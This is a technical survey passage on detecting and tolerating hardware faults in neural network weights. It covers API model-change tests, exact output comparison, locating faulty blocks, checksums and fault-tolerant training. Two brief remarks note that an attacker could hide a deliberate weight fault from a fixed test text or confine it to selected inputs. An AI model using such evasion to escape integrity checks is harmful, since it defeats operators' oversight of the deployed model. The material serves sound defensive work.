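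If healthy hardware always reproduced its tokens exactly, a single mismatch would prove that something had changed. A fault with a total variation of 0.01 changes at least 1% of tokens, so 460 tokens would give a 99% chance of seeing a mismatch, even if forward KL were only 0.001 nats. In practice, rounding differences cause a few mismatches between healthy runs, so the verifier has to average the scores over many tokens.

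Karvonen and colleagues reliably detected 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, but typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 to detect an 8-bit attention cache. Scoring each token by its probability under the trusted model doesn't require a shared seed, but it took roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens to detect changes such as rounded weights.

### Testing whether a service still runs the same model

Benchmark scores are a poor way to check which model a service is running. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that language models with rounded weights scored almost the same as the originals. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead collected completions from the service and from a reference model, then checked whether two completions from the same source agreed at more positions than two from different sources. With 250 completions from each source, the test had a median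 77.4% chance of detecting an altered model. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services in summer 2024.

Some services also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which makes a much cheaper test possible. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the prompt "x" and asked for one token. They averaged each token's log probability over two separate periods and compared the averages. To estimate how large a difference could arise by chance, they shuffled the responses between the two periods many times. The test worked well even when they had deleted only one weight in 1,024, though that is still about half a million weights in their smallest model.

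They then monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The providers they contacted either didn't reply or declined to give details. The test cannot distinguish a changed model from new hardware or software, so a weight fault would look like any other unexplained shift.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detected model changes from output tokens alone. They looked for prompts on which the top two next tokens are nearly tied, then sampled the model's output on those prompts at a very low temperature. Temperature divides the logits before softmax, so a low temperature magnifies any shift between the two tokens.

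Suppose two tokens are exactly tied and share nearly all the probability, and a fault shifts the gap between their logits by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, forward KL is 0.0000125 nats, and the lemma's estimate of the tokens needed for a 1% miss rate is about 370,000. At a temperature of 0.01, the shift becomes 1, forward KL is 0.12 nats, and the estimate falls to 38 tokens. If one token is clearly the most likely, lowering the temperature makes the fault harder to detect, because that token then takes almost all the probability with or without the fault.

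Coarse number formats make ties fairly common, which makes such prompts easier to find. The researchers sent each candidate prompt three times at temperature zero and kept those that returned different tokens. They found between 105 and 1,182 of these prompts among 20,000 candidates per model. A test that sampled five of these prompts three times each gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time.

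That is a strong result for 15 output tokens, but a single test is too unreliable to justify shutting down a server. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. They found eight such changes, one of which matched an entry in the provider's public changelog.

All these studies altered models by methods such as rounding, fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise. They did not flip individual bits, so nobody knows how well the tests would detect a single faulty weight.

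### Rare changes that averages hide

Suppose a fault causes a divergence of 8 nats on one input in 10,000 and has no effect on the rest. If the reference model was certain of its answer on the affected input, the faulty model gives that answer a probability of only 0.03%. But the fault raises the mean divergence by 0.0008 nats, which is close to the 0.00055 nats that llama.cpp's compressed storage of logits added on its own.

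A test on 1,000 random inputs has less than a 10% chance of including an affected one, and reaching a 99% chance takes about 46,000 inputs. For a divergence of 0.0008 nats, the lemma's formula gives only 5,800 inputs, which would include an affected one about 44% of the time. This estimate is far too low because the formula describes very large samples.

If the test set does include an affected input, the largest divergence reveals the corruption immediately, so the monitor should record the maximum or a very high percentile as well as the mean. For example, Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that, for 1% of tokens, chose at random between the two most likely options regardless of their probabilities. For one model on mixed hardware, the mean score couldn't separate the bug from healthy runs, but a score that gave more weight to rare, large deviations could.

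Capping scores at the 99.9th percentile generally worked well for detecting rounded weights, which change many tokens slightly. A cap at the 99.999th percentile was better for rare bugs. Running a detector with each cap covers both kinds of change, but each detector adds false alarms.

An attacker can also confine a deliberate fault's effects largely to selected inputs, as Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan found in *TFL* (2026).

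### Exact comparison with a stored response

If the hardware always gives exactly the same result for the same input, the monitor doesn't need a statistical threshold. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) runs a language model on a fixed text and compares the values just before sampling with a stored copy from the fault-free model. Any difference counts as a fault, even if the KL divergence is negligible.

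The tests used ten models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and injected 500,000 random single-bit flips into each. The ranges below cover all ten models. Overhead is the added running time when the check runs after every prompt and replies have up to 200 tokens.

| Length of test text (tokens) | Single flips detected | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% to 48% | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| 10 | 66% to 97% | 0.5% to 0.9% |
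| 200 | 91.1% to 99.8% | 1.0% to 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 96.8% to 99.9% | 3.5% to 28.9% |

A longer text probably helps because each weight multiplies more activations, so rounding is less likely to remove every trace of the flip. Most of the missed flips were in low-order bits, and they had no meaningful effect on perplexity. Running the check every few minutes instead of after every prompt would reduce the overhead.

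Testing a model on one fixed text can miss faults. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) point out in *BitFlipScope* that one text may not activate every part of the network. Mixture-of-experts models are an obvious example. An attacker who knows the text could also look for flips that don't change the model's output on it.

Exact comparison also requires reproducible arithmetic. According to Karvonen and colleagues, special software can make repeated runs match exactly on one type of hardware. Without such software, an exact check would flag a healthy model, so the engineer would have to allow for the noise floor.

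After an alarm, LM-Fix compares each layer's output with a stored reference to find the faulty layer. It then locates the damaged weights and solves linear equations to recover their original values. This method can restore up to 50 weights per layer, and its extra data takes up 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory.

### Finding the faulty block

BitFlipScope runs a clean model and a faulty one on the same inputs and compares their hidden states, the lists of activations that each block passes to the next. Its divergence is

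d = 1 − cosine similarity

The divergence between two states is 0 when they point in the same direction, and about 0.01 when the angle between them is 8 degrees. Blocks before the fault produce matching states, so the first block whose divergence exceeds the threshold should contain the fault. The threshold is the 99.9th percentile of the divergence between two runs of the clean model. Sharp rises in later blocks suggest additional faults.

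The same comparison inside the suspect block shows whether the fault is in the attention or feed-forward part. BitFlipScope then computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the stored bits, for each array of weights in that part. It compares individual weights only in arrays whose hashes differ. For a model with 16 blocks, this reduces the number of weight comparisons from 1.88 billion to 16.8 million.

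Karamat and colleagues flipped bits in two Llama models, in four blocks of each, and the method found every fault. But they had chosen the bits to do severe damage, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 61.0% to 3.2% in the smaller model. The tests therefore don't show whether the method can find a fault with a subtle effect.

BitFlipScope can also work without a clean copy of the model. It multiplies one block's contribution by factors between 0.6 and 1.4 and adds up the absolute changes in loss on questions with known answers. A damaged block stands out because strengthening it raises the loss sharply, while weakening it lowers the loss. Removing the damaged block's contribution brought the smaller model's accuracy back to 51.0%.

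### When a checksum is enough

An operator who can read a model's digital weights can find a flipped bit without a distributional test by comparing the weights' checksums with those recorded from a trusted copy. A checksum is a number computed from the stored bits. It doesn't depend on any input, so a fault that affects one request in 10,000 is as easy to find as one that affects them all. A 32-bit checksum misses about one in 4 billion random corruptions, and a cryptographic hash makes it impractical even to deliberately alter the weights without changing the hash.

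Karamat and colleagues argue that comparing all the weights with a clean copy is often impractical, because storage and network speeds limit how fast a large model can be moved. Checksums avoid this transfer, since the operator stores only short reference values and reads the weights already in memory. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 GB, which a GPU that reads 2 TB per second could scan in about 7 milliseconds if computing the checksums doesn't slow it down. By hashing every array, the operator could also find which ones had changed without having to run the model.

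Checksums don't work for an outside user, who cannot read the service's memory. They also fail on analogue hardware, where the stored values never exactly match the intended ones, so every healthy chip would trigger an alarm. They can also miss faults outside the memory being checked. If main memory holds the right weight but a cache holds a corrupted copy, the checksum may pass while the model computes with the wrong value. A test that runs the model, such as LM-Fix, can catch this kind of fault.

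A checksum gives the same alarm whether the flipped bit is the lowest mantissa bit or the top exponent bit. This rarely matters if reloading the weights removes the fault. But a fault caused by a stuck memory cell returns after every reload, so the operator has to decide whether the chip is still usable. Measuring forward KL and the changed-decision rate on typical inputs helps show how much the fault affects the model's answers.

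## Training networks whose outputs change little under faults

An engineer can train a network so that faults in its weights change its outputs less. This is useful when reloading the weights cannot repair the fault, as with a stuck memory cell or an analogue chip that stores every weight with a slight error.

Sum (2007), in *Towards an objective function based framework for fault tolerant learning*, and Leung and Sum (2008), in *A Fault-Tolerant Regularizer for RBF Networks*, developed this approach for radial basis function (RBF) networks. An RBF network has one hidden layer, and each node in it responds most strongly to inputs near a particular point. The network's output is a weighted sum of these responses:

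f(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(x)

Here φᵢ(x) is the response of node i and θᵢ is its weight. The output is a single number rather than class probabilities, so Sum gets an output distribution by treating each measured value y as f(x) plus Gaussian noise with variance S_e.

### Training for a random faulty copy

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest error J(θ), on the assumption that the hardware will use exactly those weights. In Sum's framework, the hardware runs a random faulty copy with weights θ̃, and a probability distribution P(θ̃|θ) describes which copies are likely. Training should therefore minimise the average error over copies:

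L(θ) = E[J(θ̃)]

Optimizing a network for fault-free operation can make it less tolerant of faults. Pruning, for example, removes nodes that the network doesn't need when there are no faults, but losing any of the remaining nodes then does more damage.

### Multiplicative weight noise

Suppose each weight becomes θᵢ(1 + βᵢ), where the βᵢ are independent Gaussian errors with mean zero and variance S_β. The faulty output is then f(x) + Σᵢ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(x). If the fault-free network misses the target by e = y − f(x), the expected squared error is

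e² + S_β Σᵢ θᵢ² φᵢ(x)²

The cross terms disappear because the errors are independent and have zero mean. Averaging over the training inputs turns the second term into a penalty, S_β Σᵢ gᵢθᵢ², where gᵢ is the mean of φᵢ(x)².

This penalty is a weighted form of weight decay, a standard training method that keeps weights small by adding λ Σᵢ θᵢ² to the error. It penalises a weight more if its node responds strongly, whereas ordinary weight decay treats all weights alike. With S_β = 0.01, a weight of 2 adds 0.04 to the error if gᵢ is 1, but 0.0004 if gᵢ is 0.01. The similarity explains why ordinary weight decay also makes networks more fault-tolerant.

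Matching the penalty to the hardware still helps in newer networks. *ReRAM-aware Model Finetuning addressing I-V Non-linearity and Retention Errors* (2026) derives a penalty from the measured behaviour of resistive memory cells. On a small image classifier, this penalty gave higher accuracy under simulated device noise than ordinary weight decay when their noise-free accuracy was similar.

Sum also derives a different objective from the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the training data. Averaging the Gaussian output distribution over the weight noise gives another Gaussian with the same mean and a larger variance:

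S(x) = S_e + S_β Σᵢ θᵢ² φᵢ(x)²

Take a single weight of 2, a node response of 1, a weight-noise variance of 0.01 and an output-noise variance of 0.04. The predictive variance is 0.04 + 0.01 × 2² × 1² = 0.08, twice the fault-free value. For two Gaussians with the same mean,

forward KL = ½ [ln(S/S_e) + S_e/S − 1]

which gives ½ (0.693 + 0.5 − 1), or 0.097 nats.

That figure is for the output distribution averaged over many faulty copies, but a user has only one copy. In a single copy, the noise shifts the mean by 2β and leaves the variance at 0.04, so the forward KL is (2β)²/(2 × 0.04). Averaged over copies, this KL is 0.5 nats, five times the earlier figure. Dividing the weighted weight decay penalty by 2S_e also gives 0.5 nats. Averaging squared error over faults therefore amounts to adding a penalty on the mean forward KL between the reference model and its faulty copies.

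The likelihood objective has a different effect. For each training example, it minimises

½ ln S(x) + e²/(2S(x))

If the network fits an example exactly, doubling the variance from 0.04 to 0.08 raises this likelihood loss by 0.35 nats. If it misses the target by 0.6, the same doubling lowers the loss by 1.90 nats, because a wider distribution gives a large miss a higher probability. Training can therefore favour larger, more noise-sensitive weights where the fit is poor. Extra variance never lowers squared error averaged over faults, so squared error is the better choice for keeping outputs stable. The likelihood loss also averages over the noise separately for each training example, which suits noise that changes with every reading better than a persistent weight fault.

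### Failed nodes and missing weights

A node can also fail completely, so that its output stays at zero. In an RBF network with one output, this has the same effect as a weight stuck at zero. If each node fails independently with probability p, minimising the expected squared error is equivalent to adding this term to the ordinary error:

−p Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼ θᵢ θⱼ

where hᵢⱼ is the average of φᵢ(x)φⱼ(x) over the training inputs. The term is negative when nodes that respond to the same inputs have weights of the same sign, so it rewards sharing the work. Weight decay cannot do this, because its penalty is never negative.

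For example, suppose two nodes always respond with 1, the target is always 2, and each node fails 10% of the time. The first three pairs of weights in this table give exactly 2 without faults.

| Weights | Expected squared error with faults |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.220 |
| 2 and 0 | 0.400 |
| 5 and −3 | 3.100 |
| 1.053 and 1.053 | 0.211 |

The last row is the optimum. Its weights are slightly too large for a fault-free network because they make up for the output that failures remove on average. Weight decay would have made both weights smaller than 1.

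Leung and Sum used KL divergence to derive a regulariser (a term added to the training objective) for several simultaneous node failures. Their objective compares the faulty network's distribution with that of the data, rather than with that of a reference model. With Gaussian output noise of fixed variance S_e, this divergence is the squared error divided by 2S_e, plus a constant, so both comparisons lead to the same kind of training. In their experiments, the regulariser gave better fault tolerance than several conventional methods, including ones based on weight decay, and also improved the fault-free network's performance on new data.

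The regulariser also avoids testing faulty networks one by one. A network with 50 nodes has about 10¹⁵ possible combinations of failed nodes. For a single failed node, *Training RBF network to tolerate single node fault* (Ho, Leung and Sum, 2011) describes a method with the same computational complexity as ordinary least-mean-squares training. The method still worked well with a wrongly set tuning parameter, which matters because engineers rarely know the exact fault rate.

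Later work removed other restrictions. A regulariser for missing weights, optimal in terms of KL divergence, originally required storing every training example. *Online Training for Open Faulty RBF Networks* (2014) describes a version that processes examples as they arrive and gives results close to the original's. In *A Regularizer Approach for RBF Networks Under the Concurrent Weight Failure Situation*, Leung, Wan and Feng (2017) handled missing weights and multiplicative noise together and gave a formula for estimating the faulty network's error on new data.

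Mak, Sum and Leung (2011), in *Regularizers for fault tolerant multilayer feedforward networks*, extended the approach to networks with several layers by approximating the output as a linear function of the faults. This is less well founded than in the RBF case, where the output is exactly linear in the weights, and the approximation may be inaccurate when a fault sets a large weight to zero.

### Injecting noise during training

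A simpler approach is to add random noise to the weights at each training step, but doing so does not always minimise the faulty network's error. Han, Feng and colleagues, in *Online training and its convergence for faulty networks with multiplicative weight noise*, cite a proof of this for RBF networks and propose a corrected algorithm.

The problem comes from how the simplest version updates the weights. It computes the error with noisy weights, then applies the ordinary update:

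change in θᵢ ∝ (y − f̃(x)) φᵢ(x)

where f̃(x) is the noisy output. The average of f̃(x) is f(x), so the noise cancels over many steps and leaves ordinary training. The correct gradient has an extra factor of (1 + βᵢ), because the noise multiplies the weight. That factor produces the weight decay term. With one node, a response of 1, a target of 2 and S_β = 0.01, the simple algorithm settles around a weight of 2, while the faulty network's error is lowest at 1.98.

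*Objective functions of online weight noise injection training algorithms for MLPs* corrects a similar misconception about multilayer networks. According to *Regularization effect of random node fault/noise on gradient descent*, training a multilayer network with random node failures minimises its error under those failures, but training with additive or multiplicative noise in the nodes does not minimise its error under that noise.

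### Matching a clean copy

Recent methods train the noisy network to match the outputs of a clean copy of itself, either in addition to the correct answers or instead of them. This is a form of distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce a "teacher" network's outputs. *Noisy Machines* (2020) combined distillation with noise injection for analogue hardware.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ABNAT*, start the teacher and student from the same trained model. The teacher stays fixed and free of noise, while each training step adds simulated analogue noise to the student's weights. The loss is

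task loss + 3 × KL(teacher‖student) + 50 × attention KL

The task loss compares the student's predictions with the correct labels. The middle term is forward KL on the output probabilities. The last term compares how the two networks distribute attention over parts of the image.

The main experiments used a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. The simulated hardware stores each weight as eight bits and multiplies each stored bit by 1 + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Training and testing used the same σ. The table gives accuracy in percent.

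| What the noisy network learned from | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.10 | σ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise training | 86.28 | 64.34 | 2.09 |
| Labels | 84.98 | 79.23 | 58.86 |
| Output KL | 87.21 | 82.59 | 63.29 |
| Labels and output KL | 87.20 | 82.69 | 62.45 |
| Attention KL | 86.22 | 78.68 | 12.91 |
| Labels, output KL and attention KL | 87.62 | 83.95 | 70.14 |

Training with output KL worked better than training with labels at every noise level, probably because the teacher's probabilities carry more information than a single correct class. Adding labels to output KL made almost no difference. Attention KL was weak alone, but adding it to labels and output KL improved the result by nearly eight points under the strongest noise.

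Training with strong noise lowered accuracy when the noise was absent. After training at σ = 0.20, accuracy on noise-free hardware was 69.59% with labels alone, 72.54% with output KL added and 79.29% with all three terms. The model trained without noise was more accurate than any of these even when tested at σ = 0.05. The full method took 82.9% more training time than noise training with labels alone. Matching attention only in the last four blocks cut the extra time to 40.8% and lowered average accuracy by 0.41 points.

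The results for language models are much less encouraging. At σ = 0.20, matching attention reduced Pythia-160M's perplexity from 7,682 to 1,813, and a version that also used output KL reduced Pythia-2.8B's from 2,330 to 941, but both models remained unusable.

Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, had more success with language models under milder noise. They sampled 20 billion tokens of text from the original model and trained a copy to imitate its outputs on that text. During training they added Gaussian noise to the weights, with a standard deviation of 2% to 3% of the largest weight in each channel, and clipped outlying weights after every step. They tested the copy with a noise model based on measurements from an analogue chip.

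Chip noise lowered Phi-3-mini's average accuracy over nine benchmarks from 70.03% to 62.02%. The retrained model scored 66.22% with the noise, so retraining cut the loss from 8.01 to 3.81 points. Noise also lowered the original model's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 82.0% to 73.3%, but lowered the retrained model's rate only from 81.5% to 80.7%.

Training a copy to imitate the original model worked much better than training it to predict the text itself. In a smaller test without weight noise at evaluation, the distilled copy averaged 66.97%, compared with 58.92% for the other. Retraining with clipping alone raised accuracy under weight noise by 2.52 points, and adding noise injection raised it by only another 0.52. Clipping helps because the chip scales its range to the largest weight, so without outliers the smaller weights use more of that range and are larger relative to the noise.

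Accuracy alone doesn't show whether training has stabilised the output distribution. In *Sustainable Deployment of Deep Neural Networks on Non-Volatile Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2025), ordinary noise training raised accuracy but made the network less certain of its correct answers. The paper measured this with KL divergence from the correct label, which equals the log loss when there is a single correct class. A direct test of stability would measure forward KL between the noise-free and noisy outputs before and after training. Measuring how far the retrained model has moved from the original is also useful, because a network could become stable by giving similar, uninformative answers to every input.

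### Why high-order bit flips are different

Training a network with small noise added to its weights makes its output less sensitive to weight errors of similar size. Flipping a high-order bit can cause a much larger error. Suppose an engineer trains a network with noise whose standard deviation is 2% of the largest weight, then stores the weights as 8-bit integers. Flipping a weight's top bit changes it by 128 steps, which is about the size of the largest weight and 50 times the standard deviation of the training noise.

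The network may still tolerate the flip, because training noise affects all the weights at once. If an output sums 3,000 products and every activation is 1, the noise gives the output an error with a standard deviation of 1.1 times the largest weight. The flip causes an error of about 1.0 on the same scale, which is well within the range the network was trained to handle. But if the flipped weight multiplies an activation of 30, its error rises to 30, while the standard deviation of the noise error rises only to 1.25. The single-bit collapses that *Rotated Robustness* traced in OPT-125M all involved such an unusually large activation.

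Faults in floating-point weights are harder to train for, because a flip in the top exponent bit causes an enormous error. Training with small noise, however long, doesn't make a network robust to errors that large. Clipping the weights during training doesn't limit the error either, because the flip happens afterwards.

Protection against bit flips may not carry over to analogue noise. Rotating activations prevented collapses under bit flips in *Rotated Robustness*. Büchel and colleagues tested SpinQuant, which combines learned rotations with 4-bit rounding, and found that the average accuracy of a SpinQuant version of Phi-3-mini fell from 63.30% to 28.71% under chip noise, a far larger drop than the original model's. The rounding may be partly responsible, so the result doesn't show that rotation itself is harmful.

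Training could also average over bit flips. But at realistic error rates, random sampling would almost never produce a dangerous flip, and in floating point a single one could overwhelm the average or make it undefined. Error-correcting codes handle these faults more directly. In *SANAI*, unprotected language models collapsed at every nonzero bit error rate tested, while models with error correction kept nearly their original perplexity with up to 6% of bits wrong.

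A range check could also reduce large errors to a size that the network can be trained to tolerate. If the hardware replaces any weight outside its layer's normal range with zero, a flip in the top exponent bit has the same effect as removing the weight, the kind of fault Leung and Sum's regularisers were designed for. The check would miss flips that leave the weight within the normal range, including many sign flips.
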